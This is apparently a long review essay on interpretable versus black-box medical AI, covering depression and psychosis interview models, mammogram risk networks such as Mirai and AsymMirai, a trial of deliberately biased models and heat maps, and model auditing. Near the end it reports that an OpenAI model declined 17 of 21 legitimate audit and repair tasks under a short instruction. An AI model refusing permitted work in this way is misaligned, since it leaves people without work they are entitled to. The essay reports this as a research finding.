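One compromise between the two approaches is to have a language model rate named symptoms from the interview, then combine the ratings in a logistic regression. The PHQ-8 is simpler still because it gives every symptom the same weight. Suppose a language model gives a participant 2 for low mood, 2 for loss of interest, 3 for poor sleep, 2 for tiredness, 1 for feelings of worthlessness, 1 for poor concentration and 0 for the other two symptoms. The total is 11, which counts as depression. A doctor then checks the transcript and finds that the sleep problems ended last year, but the form covers only the past two weeks. Changing that rating to 0 lowers the total to 8, which is below the threshold.

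Ishikawa and Duke tested a language model's ratings on all 275 E-DAIC interviews. They gave OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b a transcript of both speakers and asked it to estimate the eight PHQ-8 scores, their total and a probability of depression. They compared it with a smaller network trained on the participants' words and always tested on people excluded from its training data.

| Model | AUC | Found, of 86 with depression | False alarms, of 189 without |
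|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, no training on these interviews | 0.825 | 58 | 51 |
| Trained text network | 0.647 | 43 | 48 |
| Network given the language model's probability | 0.768 | 54 | 34 |

The language model ranked people far better than the trained network, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Combining the two reduced false alarms but ranked people less accurately than the language model alone. The language model's input also included the interviewer's questions. It wasn't trained on the labels, so it couldn't have learned the interviewer's habits from them, but it could still have inferred a past diagnosis from a question about therapy.

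This is good evidence for using language models to assess interviews, but weaker evidence for the compromise, because the researchers used the model's own overall probability rather than a regression on the eight ratings. Another of their experiments suggests that such a regression could do well. The trained text model's predicted probability was 0.42 higher, on average, for passages full of talk about symptoms than for other passages from the same people. If most of the useful information is explicit talk about symptoms, a list of named symptoms may lose little of it.

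Asking a language model for a structured assessment can also improve its answers. *Dep-LLM* (2026) compared a plain request for a classification with a request for a structured assessment of several factors, and the structured request did better with 19 of 21 models on DAIC-WOZ.

### Psychosis risk and explanations for clinicians

*CHiRPE* (Fong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) organises a black-box model around symptoms. The system takes the transcript of a standard interview used to identify young people at high risk of psychosis and divides it into 15 symptom areas by matching the interviewer's questions to the script. A language model summarises each area, and a version of BERT, a smaller transformer, classifies each summary as high-risk or healthy. The system's prediction is the majority label.

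The data were 943 transcripts from 581 people at 24 sites. The system correctly classified about 91% of test transcripts, compared with 84% for the same kind of transformer without the division and summaries. Since 83.6% of the transcripts came from people at high risk, labeling every transcript high-risk would have been about as accurate as the 84% model. The clearest improvement was among healthy people. One version correctly classified 81% of their transcripts, up from 40%, while its detection rate for people at high risk fell from 96% to 93%.

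These figures measure how well the system reproduces the judgement of trained research assistants, which the interview is designed to inform. They don't show whether it can predict who will develop psychosis. The summaries also cover what the interviewer asked, and interviewers may ask more when an answer worries them. Fong and colleagues don't report running a test using only the interviewer's words or comparing the system with a regression on symptom ratings.

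The researchers asked 28 clinicians and research assistants to rate seven ways of explaining a prediction. All seven used SHAP scores to find the parts of the interview that most influenced the prediction.

| Explanation | Average rating, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| Chart of influential words | 2.18 |
| Transcript with coloured words | 2.50 |
| Chart of symptom areas | 3.71 |
| One written summary | 4.08 |
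| Several written summaries | 4.21 |
| Most influential sentences | 4.25 |
| Symptom chart with a written summary | 4.32 |

The four highest-rated formats didn't differ reliably, but all four were rated much higher than the two based on single words. The study measured which explanations participants found easy to interpret, not whether participants made better decisions. The questionnaire had told them that the system was more than 90% accurate and "very exciting", which may have raised all the ratings.

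The written summaries have a further weakness because another language model produces them. An automatic check found that 6.76% of their statements contradicted the source. The influential sentences scored about as well and don't require this extra generation step, because the system picks them from summaries it has already made.

### Whether a readable weight is enough

In a regression on symptoms rated by a language model, a doctor can see how much poor sleep adds to the log-odds, but not how the model rated the patient's sleep. The model might have relied on what the patient said about sleep, or it might have inferred poor sleep from a diagnosis of depression. In the second case, the weight labelled "poor sleep" would partly measure the diagnosis.

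A low rating can be just as ambiguous. *Using Large Language Models to Measure Symptom Severity in Patients At Risk* (2025) reports that a language model tended to underestimate symptoms that patients hadn't mentioned in open interviews. A rating of 0 for guilt could therefore mean that the patient feels none or that nobody asked. The system should give "not discussed" as a separate answer, because the regression would otherwise treat symptoms that weren't discussed as absent.

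Researchers have begun to study how language models represent symptoms internally. In *Interpretable Symptom Vectors for Depression in a Large Language Model*, Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) found separate internal signals for different groups of symptoms. The strength of these signals followed clinicians' rankings of severity for mood, physical symptoms and suicidality. This suggests that a model can represent symptoms separately, but it doesn't show that the model uses those signals when asked for a rating.

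The whole system is therefore still a black box, but it is much easier to check than a network that goes straight from a recording to a probability. Nobody can fully inspect how clinicians reach their ratings either, and hospitals accept those ratings partly because two clinicians can rate the same patient and compare results. A hospital could test a language model the same way, symptom by symptom, and require it to quote the passage behind each rating. The hospital would have to repeat the test whenever the supplier changed the model, because the regression's weights would have been fitted using the old model's ratings.

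## Breast cancer risk: questionnaires against networks that read mammograms

Mammograms are harder to summarise than interviews, which doctors can reduce to ratings of a few named symptoms while keeping much of the useful information. A screening examination usually consists of four X-ray images, two of each breast, with millions of pixels in total. The established risk calculators use at most one fact from these images, the density of the breast tissue.

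### What the calculators use

The best-known calculators are the Gail, Tyrer-Cuzick, BOADICEA and Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium (BCSC) models. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging* explains that they use different combinations of facts such as age, family history, past biopsies, age at first period and genetic test results. Doctors use the results to decide which women to offer extra scans or preventive drugs. American guidelines count a five-year risk of 3% or more as elevated, according to Oncology Practice Management's *AI-Based Breast Cancer Risk Technology Fetches FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*.

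The BCSC model needs only age, ethnicity, breast cancer in close relatives, earlier benign biopsies and breast density. Roughly, it multiplies the usual risk for a woman's age and ethnicity by a factor for each of the others. In an invented example, the usual five-year risk is 1.4%, a mother with breast cancer multiplies it by 1.6, and dense breasts multiply it by 1.4. The woman's risk is 1.4% × 1.6 × 1.4, or about 3.1%, and her doctor can see that it would be below the 3% threshold if either factor were absent.

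These calculators rank women by risk only moderately well. *Artificial Intelligence Algorithm for Subclinical Breast Cancer Detection* gives AUCs between 0.56 and 0.71 for the Gail, BCSC and Tyrer-Cuzick models. Most women answer the questions similarly, and the density category adds little information because radiologists put most women into the middle two of its four levels.

### How Mirai estimates risk from an image

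Mirai is a deep network that estimates a woman's risk of breast cancer for each of the next five years from the four standard mammogram images. *Applying artificial intelligence technology to assist with breast cancer diagnosis* reports that Mirai's developers trained it on 210,819 examinations of 56,786 patients at Massachusetts General Hospital.

Mirai first runs each image through a convolutional network, which passes small filters across the image and combines their outputs over many layers. This produces a grid of learned features, with a list of numbers for each region of the breast. A transformer then combines the features from all four images. Mirai also estimates clinical risk factors from the images, so it can work without a questionnaire.

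The last part produces a starting score b and a yearly addition h, which can't be negative:

score for year k = b + h₁ + h₂ + … + hₖ

Mirai converts each score to a probability. The score can only stay the same or rise as the prediction period lengthens, so a woman's five-year risk is never lower than her four-year risk.

Before Mirai, the same team had compared an earlier image network with clinical models. The established Tyrer-Cuzick calculator had an AUC of 0.62, a newly fitted logistic regression on standard clinical risk factors 0.67, the network 0.68, and a model that combined images and risk factors 0.70. The network was clearly more accurate than Tyrer-Cuzick, but its AUC was only 0.01 higher than the new regression's. The combined model did best, which suggests that the images and the questionnaire contain partly different information.

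### Five networks and one calculator

The most useful study for this comparison is *Comparison of Mammography AI Algorithms with a Clinical Risk Model* (Arasu, Habel, Achacoso et al., 2023), which tested the BCSC model and five image networks on women screened at Kaiser Permanente Northern California in 2016. Of the 324,009 eligible women, none of whom had visible cancer after the examination and any follow-up tests, 4,584 developed breast cancer by August 2021.

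Running five networks on every mammogram would have taken too much computing, so the researchers used all the women with cancer and a random 4.2% of the whole group. They weighted the results so that each cancer-free woman in the sample counted for about 24 women.

Mirai was the only network trained to predict cancer up to five years ahead. The other four were built to find cancers that were already present or would appear within two years. The last column shows the AUC of a Cox regression that combined each network's score with the BCSC score and allowed nonlinear effects.

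| Model | Longest period in training | Cancer within 1 year | Cancer in years 1–2 | Cancer in years 1–5 | Years 1–5, with BCSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCSC | 5 years | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.61 | |
| Mirai | 5 years | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| MammoScreen | 2 years | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| ProFound AI | 2 years | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Mia | 1 year | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| GMIC | 3 months | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

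All five networks ranked women by risk more accurately than the BCSC model in every period, though some of the differences were too small to pass the study's strict test for significance. MammoScreen and Mia did best in the first year, probably because some of the cancers diagnosed that year were already in the images and the radiologist had missed them. Their lead over BCSC shrank in later years, but Mirai's stayed at about 0.06, so Mirai must be using something in apparently healthy tissue that predicts later cancer.

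Adding the questionnaire raised the AUC for years 1–5 by 0.01 for Mirai and ProFound AI, and by 0.02 or 0.03 for the other three networks. So a clinic that already has Mirai's score would learn little more about most women by asking the BCSC questions.

The BCSC model may have been at a slight disadvantage. The researchers couldn't distinguish some higher-risk benign biopsy results from ordinary ones, and some family histories may have been missing. They also used the published model rather than fitting a new one to the Kaiser patients. The earlier comparison with a new logistic regression suggests refitting could matter, although part of the difference surely comes from the images.

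Suppose Kaiser offered extra scans to the tenth of women with the highest scores, about 32,400 people. The BCSC model's top tenth included 919 of the 4,584 cancers. The networks' top tenths included roughly 1,100 to 1,280, or 24% to 28%. With the same number of scans, using a network would therefore include at least 180 more cancers in the group offered them, but even the best network would leave 72% of the cancers outside that group.

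### Calibration and results elsewhere

The BCSC model was much better calibrated than Mirai, the only network of the five that gave probabilities. The number of cancers observed was between 1.02 and 1.08 times the number the BCSC model predicted, depending on the risk group. For Mirai, the ratio was between 0.49 and 0.76. If Mirai gave a woman a risk of 3%, just enough to count as elevated, the true figure would have been between about 1.5% and 2.3%.

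Arasu and colleagues suggest that this happened because Mirai's developers had calibrated it on examinations that included cancers visible at the time. Recalibrating Mirai on local patients could correct this.

Visible cancers also explain some of Mirai's higher scores in earlier studies. *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Personalization in Breast Cancer Screening* reports C-indices of 0.76 to 0.81 in the original American, Swedish and Taiwanese test sets. In a later test on patients from Emory University, the five-year AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.71 when researchers removed diagnostic mammograms, which doctors often order because they suspect a problem. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, a December 2025 review, gives five-year AUCs of 0.65 to 0.71 in ordinary practice.

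*Validation of the Mirai model for predicting breast cancer risk* reports that Mirai did less well in a group of Mexican women, with an overall C-index of 0.63. The C-index was 0.63 for images from Hologic machines and 0.55 for images from IMS machines. The confidence intervals overlap widely, so the machine may not be the cause of the difference, but a clinic with IMS equipment would have good reason to test Mirai on its own patients before using it.

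Most of the AUCs above measure predictions from a single examination. Using several years of images might improve predictions. *AI-Based Risk Scores From Screening Mammograms Predict Cancer Risk* (Gotkine and Sohrabi, 2026) describes a study in which risk scores rose over time in women who developed cancer and stayed stable in women who didn't.

### Comparing the left breast with the right

*Are better AI algorithms for breast cancer detection also better* describes Mirai as largely a black box and says it isn't clear why the model appears to perform well. Mirai's code and weights are public, but its complexity makes it hard to understand. Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues (2024), in *AsymMirai*, found a partial answer by replacing the images of one breast with mirror images of the other, so that the two sides matched. Mirai then gave a low risk every time, even when the images contained a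 lesion that needed further investigation.

This suggests that Mirai depends heavily on differences between a woman's breasts. But real patients don't have perfectly symmetrical breasts, so the unfamiliar images may also have affected its predictions. The earlier study of the detection network supports the first explanation, because the difference between that network's scores for the two breasts predicted later cancer as accurately as its score for the whole examination did.

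Donnelly and colleagues then built a simpler network, AsymMirai, around this comparison. It keeps Mirai's convolutional network and drops the transformer. The calculation has four steps:

1. The convolutional network turns each of the four images into a grid of features.
2. For each of the two views, one from above and one from the side at an angle, the program measures how much the left and right features differ at each matching location.
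3. It finds the window with the largest difference in each view. A window covers 1/25 of the image.
4. It averages the two largest differences to get the woman's score.

As a formula, with d(w) for the difference in window w:

score = ½ × (largest d(w) from above + largest d(w) from the side)

Suppose the largest differences are 0.70 and 0.40. The score is then 0.55, and Donnelly and colleagues counted anything above 0.50 as high. The program draws a red box around each window, so a radiologist can see which tissue produced the score. If the 0.70 came from a fold of skin, the radiologist would know to disregard the result.

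Donnelly and colleagues compared the two models on 16,314 Emory patients, although only 5,419 had enough follow-up for the five-year figures.

| Cancer within | Mirai | AsymMirai |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 2 years | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| 3 years | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| 4 years | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| 5 years | 0.71 | 0.66 |

A direct test on the same examinations found a significant difference between the two models in every row, though the paper calls their performance similar and points out that the intervals overlap. At five years, AsymMirai puts 34% of pairs in the wrong order, compared with 29% for Mirai. If it trailed Mirai by as much at Kaiser, its AUC there would be about 0.62, almost the same as the BCSC model's 0.61. A clinic that wanted a readable model could then use the questionnaire, which is readable throughout.

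The loss in accuracy was larger for African American women. For them, the five-year AUC was 0.61 with AsymMirai and 0.68 with Mirai, compared with 0.70 and 0.74 for white women. Donnelly and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy of both models to the original training data, only 3.75% of which came from African American patients. AsymMirai reuses the convolutional network trained on those data, so simplifying the final calculation could not remove the problem.

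### What a radiologist can check

AsymMirai's coloured maps show the differences that go into its score, unlike the heat maps that researchers often add to a black box afterwards, which can be misleading. In one case, AsymMirai rated a woman with implants as moderate risk because one image included the implant and its counterpart did not. In another, a technician had positioned a breast badly. A radiologist could recognise both errors from the boxes marked on the images.

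Mirai correctly ranked the woman with implants as low-risk. The woman in the badly positioned case didn't develop cancer either, but Mirai ranked her risk above 84% of examinations, and its output didn't show why. So AsymMirai sometimes makes mistakes that Mirai avoids, but its mistakes are easier to find. Donnelly and colleagues didn't test whether radiologists would reliably catch these mistakes, or whether they would also dismiss some correct warnings.

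The location of the boxes may offer another check. Among 183 women whose boxes stayed in nearly the same place from one examination to the next, AsymMirai's three-year AUC was 0.92. This finding needs confirmation, because the researchers seem to have chosen the cutoff for "nearly the same place" after seeing the results. At five years, the group had only 59 women, five of whom had cancer.

A radiologist can see where AsymMirai found a difference between the breasts, but not which property of the tissue it measured there, because the learned features remain opaque. AsymMirai also explains only part of Mirai. The correlation between their scores was about 0.70, so AsymMirai's scores account for roughly half the variation in Mirai's. When the two models disagree about a woman, nobody can explain Mirai's score.

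GMIC, one of the networks in the Kaiser study, offers a similar compromise. It first marks suspicious regions in the whole image and then examines them in detail. A radiologist can check which regions it selected, but the selection again depends on learned features.

### When networks learned to recognise the hospital

The main argument for checking these networks comes from a 2018 study by Zech, Badgeley and colleagues on networks that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays. About 34% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those from the National Institutes of Health. Ranking the combined X-rays by hospital alone could therefore predict pneumonia with an AUC of 0.86.

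A network trained on both collections had an AUC of 0.93 on new patients from the same two places, but 0.82 on patients from Indiana University. To find out why, the researchers trained a network to identify the hospital, and it was right more than 99.9% of the time. Heat maps highlighted the corners of the images, where technicians place metal markers to show left and right. When the researchers created training sets with larger differences in pneumonia rates between the hospitals, the networks did better on patients from those hospitals, but not on patients from Indiana.

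DeGrave, Janizek and Lee described an even clearer case in 2021, involving covid-19. Many developers had trained networks on X-rays of covid patients from one collection and X-rays of other people from another. The networks seemed almost perfect, but their accuracy fell sharply at new hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues used a second network to redraw X-rays from one group so that they resembled the other. The changes included text markers and the position of the shoulders, which have nothing to do with covid but predicted the label, as Ellie's follow-up questions did in the depression interviews.

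Mirai's developers tried to prevent this by training a second network to predict the mammography machine from the first network's features, and adjusting the first network to make those predictions fail. The weak result on IMS machines in Mexico suggests that this method may not work for every new machine. AsymMirai has some protection because both breasts are normally imaged on the same machine on the same day, so a mark common to both images should largely cancel out. If a mark appears on only one side, the red box may reveal it.

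### The first authorised products

American regulators rely mainly on testing. In May 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised Allix5, a network from Clairity that predicts five-year breast cancer risk from a mammogram. Radiologists may consider its output only after they have finished interpreting the images. For this type of product, the FDA doesn't require manufacturers to make the network interpretable, but they must test it on independent data and report ranking and calibration separately by study site, demographic group and imaging machine. They must also show that the output is stable when equipment or positioning changes, and monitor performance after sales begin.

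Allix5 had an AUC of 0.70 on 77,511 examinations, above its target of 0.64, according to Innolitics' *Allix5*, a summary of the FDA's records. The target was low, since some questionnaires have scored higher. The study also didn't show that Allix5 works for women with breast implants, and an average over all patients can hide this kind of limitation.

In November 2026 the FDA cleared DeepHealth's Mammo Risk, which estimates breast cancer risk over three, four and five years. Hall (2026), in *Mammography News*, reports that it is the first cleared product of this kind to work with 3D mammograms, which more than 90% of American mammography facilities can now take. Another product, Prognosia Breast, has the FDA's "breakthrough" designation (Siteman Cancer Center, *AI-Based Breast Cancer Risk Technology Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*). The designation can speed up review but doesn't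 authorise sales.

Testing by site and machine should expose a shortcut that works at one hospital and fails at another, but DeGrave and colleagues warned that some shortcuts work at new hospitals too. A mammogram network might, for example, respond to the small metal clip that doctors often leave in the breast after a biopsy. Women who have had a biopsy are at higher risk everywhere, so the network would pass the tests, even though doctors could get the same information by asking patients whether they have had a biopsy.

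## The trial that tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a biased model

Testing can miss some shortcuts, so many people want clinicians to be a final check. The clinician would see an explanation beside each prediction, such as AsymMirai's red boxes, and reject any prediction that depended on something irrelevant. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested this idea with heat maps in a randomised trial published in *JAMA* in 2023.

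### How the trial worked

The researchers recruited 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients in 13 American states. In a web survey, each clinician read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, whose lungs had suddenly stopped working well enough. The descriptions included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, the clinician judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was a cause. The researchers measured accuracy as the share of these judgements that were right.

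According to The Hospitalist, clinicians first judged two of the nine cases without help, which set the baseline, then six with a model's predictions and one with advice from an imaginary colleague. Three of the six predictions came from a sound model and three from models the researchers had deliberately biased. For example, according to Malcom and Smith in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one biased model gave patients aged 80 or older a high probability of pneumonia.

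The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see a heat map with each prediction and 231 to see the predictions alone. The heat map coloured the parts of the X-ray that had most influenced the model. For the biased models, it highlighted features unrelated to the disease, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team thought these errors were obvious and expected clinicians to notice them.

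### The effect on accuracy

AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* gives the accuracy for each kind of help.

| Help | Accuracy | Change from baseline, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | |
| Sound model | 75.9% | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Sound model with heat map | 77.4% | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model with heat map | 63.9% | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

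Clinicians made three judgements about each patient, so a biased model without heat maps caused about one extra mistake for every three patients. Most of these were false alarms, in which clinicians diagnosed a disease the patient didn't have.

The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy about four times as much as the sound model raised it. On these estimates, using a model without heat maps would reduce a hospital's overall accuracy if the model went wrong in this way for more than about one patient in five.

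Heat maps reduced the harm from the biased model by 2.3 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2. They may have had no effect or prevented up to about two-thirds of the loss. The trial is strong evidence that heat maps don't fully protect clinicians, but it can't show that they are useless. It also doesn't establish that heat maps made the sound model more helpful, because the difference was only 1.5 points and the intervals with and without heat maps overlap substantially.

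Healthcare Dive reports that nearly 67% of the participants didn't know a model could be systematically biased. The researchers suggest that training might help and that written explanations might work better than images.

### What the trial left open

The participants had a median age of 34 and were answering a survey, with no real patient at risk. A doctor who used the same model every day might learn its weaknesses or stop checking it. The researchers also asked for treatment recommendations, but the accuracy figures cover only diagnoses, so they don't measure how many patients would have received the wrong treatment. No group used an interpretable model, so the trial didn't test whether replacing the network with a logistic regression would have protected anyone.

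Another experiment found little benefit from heat maps, this time with a model that nobody had deliberately biased. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without help, 87.7% with a model's predictions and 88.5% when they also had heat maps. The last increase was not statistically significant. The surgeons went through the three conditions in sequence, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

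The review rated only eight of its studies, or 15.7%, as having a low risk of bias. One of those eight randomly assigned 118 people to three kinds of explanation. Participants understood and trusted the model most when they saw counterfactual explanations, which show how an image would have to change to get a different answer from the model. But more trust helps only when the model is right, and the participants weren't medical experts.

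### Whether an explanation matches the model

Rudin argues that hospitals should stop explaining black boxes and use interpretable models instead. One premise is that explanations are unfaithful, meaning they don't accurately describe what the model calculates. If an explanation agrees with the model for 90% of patients, it is wrong for the other 10%, and a doctor can't tell which patients those are. An explanation can even reproduce a model's predictions while using different facts. For instance, race might seem to explain a score that the model calculated only from age and criminal record, because race is correlated with both.

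Another problem with heat maps is that they show which parts of an image a network used but not how it used them. In Rudin's example, which uses a photograph of a dog, the network's heat maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost the same.

Researchers can measure how unfaithful explanations are. *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested six explanation methods on networks that used hospital records to predict death, length of stay and a dangerous complication of diabetes. Each method marks the entries in a record that it rates as important. The researchers then removed entries and measured how far the prediction fell.

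Suppose a network gives a patient a 70% risk of death. If removing the marked entries lowers the risk to 30%, the method's comprehensiveness is 0.40, and higher is better. If removing all the other entries lowers the risk only to 65%, its sufficiency is 0.05, and lower is better. The researchers combined the two:

score = comprehensiveness × (1 − sufficiency) = 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.38

They compared each method with marking entries at random, across up to nine combinations of network and task.

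| Method | How it rates an entry | Beat random marking |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | Tracks the prediction as each value moves from a reference to the patient's own | 9 of 9 |
| SHAP | Averages the effect of adding the entry to many combinations of others | 9 of 9 |
| Chefer | Combines the network's attention weights with their effect on the prediction | 6 of 6 |
| GIM | Uses gradients adjusted for networks with attention | 7 of 9 |
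| DeepLIFT | Compares activity in each layer with a reference | 6 of 9 |
| LIME | Fits a simple linear model around the patient | 6 of 9 |

Attention weights control how much a transformer uses each entry when it processes the others, and researchers often present these weights as an explanation. Chefer's method, which works only on networks with attention, beat Integrated Gradients in four of six direct comparisons. Integrated Gradients beat SHAP in seven of nine.

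These results support part of Rudin's criticism, since a hospital that chose LIME could sometimes do better by marking entries at random. But they show that some methods consistently find entries that matter to the network, so explanations are not all equally untrustworthy.

Fan and colleagues also recommend against SHAP because explaining all 137,778 predictions of death would take about 300 hours. That is a serious problem for someone checking a whole population, but a doctor with one patient would wait about eight seconds on average.

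In the Michigan trial, clinicians still followed the biased models' predictions when heat maps correctly showed that the models were using irrelevant parts of the X-ray. This is a further problem, which more faithful explanations wouldn't solve.

Rudin's other main premise is that an interpretable model can usually predict as well as a black box. Earlier sections support this for suicide risk and for many tabular clinical datasets, but AsymMirai lost about 0.05 of AUC by simplifying only part of Mirai. Rudin's proposed rule allows for such differences, because it would ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions only if an interpretable model performed equally well. A weaker version would require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. The VHA would then have had to publish a comparison between its new ensemble and an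 up-to-date regression.

### The comparison with aspirin and lithium

London (2019) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* that doctors don't have to understand a model before they trust it. He points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and still don't know exactly why lithium stabilises mood. Patients care more about whether a treatment works than about why. A less accurate model puts patients at risk, so London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless other benefits make up for the lost accuracy. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) sets out this argument and replies to it.

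Hatherley and colleagues answer that even an accurate model improves health only if clinicians use it well, and they may ignore a model they don't understand. In some cases, a slightly less accurate model that clinicians follow could therefore do more good. That is possible, but the Michigan clinicians followed black-box predictions that they should have rejected.

A more serious weakness in the comparison with drugs is that doctors trust lithium because trials compared patients who took it with patients who didn't, and most tests of prediction models include no such comparison. The pneumonia models would have passed those tests despite treating asthma as protective. London's argument therefore supports using a black box after a trial has shown that patients do better with it, but it is a much weaker reason to use one because it has a high AUC.

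London and Rudin disagree less than their language suggests. London objects to giving up accuracy for simplicity, whereas Rudin argues that developers seldom have to. If a regression and a network predict equally well, London's argument is no reason to choose the network.

### Validation instead of explanation

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, share Rudin's distrust of explanations but propose a different remedy. They argue that explanations give false assurance and that hospitals should rely on thorough validation instead. Their argument assumes that doctors can't reliably judge from an explanation whether a particular prediction is right, and that tests on new patients can show how well a model works even if nobody understands it.

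Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* summarises a similar argument by Babic and colleagues, who call the understanding people get from post-hoc explanations "ersatz". In their view, a doctor who is given an explanation feels better informed but doesn't know much more about how the model works.

The trial supports the case for validation. If testers had compared the biased pneumonia model's predictions with correct diagnoses in patients over 80, they would have found the bias without a heat map. But an overall AUC could have hidden it, so validation must check the relevant patient groups separately.

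Validation also depends on correct labels. If doctors often miss heart failure in women, a model trained on their diagnoses can learn to underestimate women's risk, and test data from the same doctors will make its predictions look accurate. Someone who inspects the model and sees that being female sharply lowers predicted risk at least has a reason to question the records. Validation and inspection can reveal different errors, so a hospital has good reason to do both.

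### Whether people catch errors in a readable model

Rudin's proposal would eliminate unfaithful explanations, but people would still have to notice when an interpretable model was wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether they do in four experiments with 3,800 members of the public. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear regression. Some saw the regression's weights and others saw only its predictions. The regression appeared to use either two features or eight, but every version gave the same prediction for most apartments.

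People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing what it would predict. But they didn't follow its predictions more closely than people with the eight-feature black box, even though following them would have made their estimates more accurate.

The researchers then included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it valued this apartment at $700,000 more than if it had one bathroom. People who saw the weights had the information needed to spot the mistake, yet in the first experiment they corrected the price less than people who didn't. The second experiment, with prices closer to the national average, gave the same result.

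In the third experiment, participants made their own estimates before they saw the model, and seeing the weights no longer put them at a disadvantage. In the fourth, the disadvantage returned, except among participants who saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. The warning improved everyone's estimates. The researchers think the weights had overloaded people with information and distracted them from the apartment.

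The participants weren't experts, and little depended on their answers. A doctor would probably spot a dangerous weight in a clinical model more easily than a member of the public would spot a weight that overprices a bathroom. Even so, the experiments are good evidence that showing people a formula doesn't by itself make them better at catching its errors.

They also suggest two inexpensive precautions. Clinicians could record their own judgement before seeing a prediction, as the FDA already expects of radiologists who use Allix5. Software could also warn them about unusual patients, although this would probably not have exposed the bias in the trial's pneumonia model, because an 80-year-old with breathing trouble is an ordinary hospital patient.

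### Benefits for developers and auditors

Developers can study a model for weeks before it affects a patient, and they know how hospitals collected the data. Reading the pneumonia rules, for example, revealed the asthma problem. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (2024) describes a model of deaths in intensive care that turned out to rely on visits by a priest. Such visits predict death well, but the model's predictions would go wrong if a hospital arranged the visits differently. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues could also tell from a model's weight on bathrooms which apartments it would get wrong.

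Post-hoc explanations can help developers too. Each clinician in the Michigan trial saw only three predictions from biased models, but a developer who looked at heat maps for a hundred patients over 80 would probably notice that the maps kept highlighting the same irrelevant areas.

Auditors work outside the development team, for example at a hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. A published list of variables can be enough to start an investigation, as it was for the veterans' model. An auditor can test a network by entering data for many invented patients and seeing how the predictions change. Language models can now do much of this work.

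Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, tested this on small networks that predicted death after bleeding around the brain. The patients were simulated, so they knew exactly what each network should have learned. They trained one network on data that under-recorded deaths among women farmers over 65, as might happen if families took dying patients home. For that group, its predicted log-odds of death were 1.60 lower than a network trained on correct data would give, so it would estimate a risk of about 8% for a patient whose risk should have been 30%.

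GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, found the affected group in all six attempts when it could run calculations. It also identified hidden relationships in all 39 runs on other networks with up to 38,401 weights, and raised no false alarms in 21 runs on networks without them. When it had to read the weights without calculating, it became unreliable at 3,457 weights. With only a short default instruction, it declined 17 of 21 audit and repair tasks, usually because it treated the question as too loosely defined, but a longer instruction solved that problem.

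GPT-6 Astra did as well when it could see only the networks' predictions as when it also had their weights. A company could therefore keep its weights secret and still allow a thorough audit, if auditors could run as many test patients as they needed. A well-designed conventional script matched the other GPT models on the audit, so the main advantage of a language model may be that it can design the tests itself.

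These networks had at most 20 named inputs. An auditor can easily vary age or occupation, but it is much harder to vary every property of a mammogram that might matter. An audit also can't show why women farmers have low predicted risks. Someone has to find out whether they die less often or whether the hospital failed to record their deaths.

### Benefits for clinicians and patients

Clinicians seem to care less about how a model calculates its output than about what to do with it. Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians wanted to know how to act on a prediction, while the experts focused on technical details and performance figures. The clinicians mostly relied on institutions to establish that a system was trustworthy, but said they had little legal or organisational support when it made a mistake.

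Thai and Lum (2026) interviewed 27 doctors and nurses at Singapore General Hospital, which has used a machine-learning model to predict risk after surgery since 2023. Staff found the model promising for unclear cases but of little use in routine ones, where it mostly confirmed what they already thought. They didn't know what they were required to do when a score was high. They also trusted the model less because they couldn't see its inputs and had little evidence that it improved patients' outcomes.

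Both studies are small, and the things people ask for may not improve their decisions. But much of what these clinicians wanted doesn't require an interpretable model. A hospital can list a network's inputs, set out what staff should do at each level of risk and publish the results.

An interpretable model also helps a clinician adjust its estimate when the patient has a problem that the data don't cover. The head-injury formula, for example, has no weight for newer blood thinners, but its weight for older ones gives a doctor a rough idea of how much to raise the estimate. A list of a network's inputs would show that the newer drugs were missing, but not how much to adjust for them.

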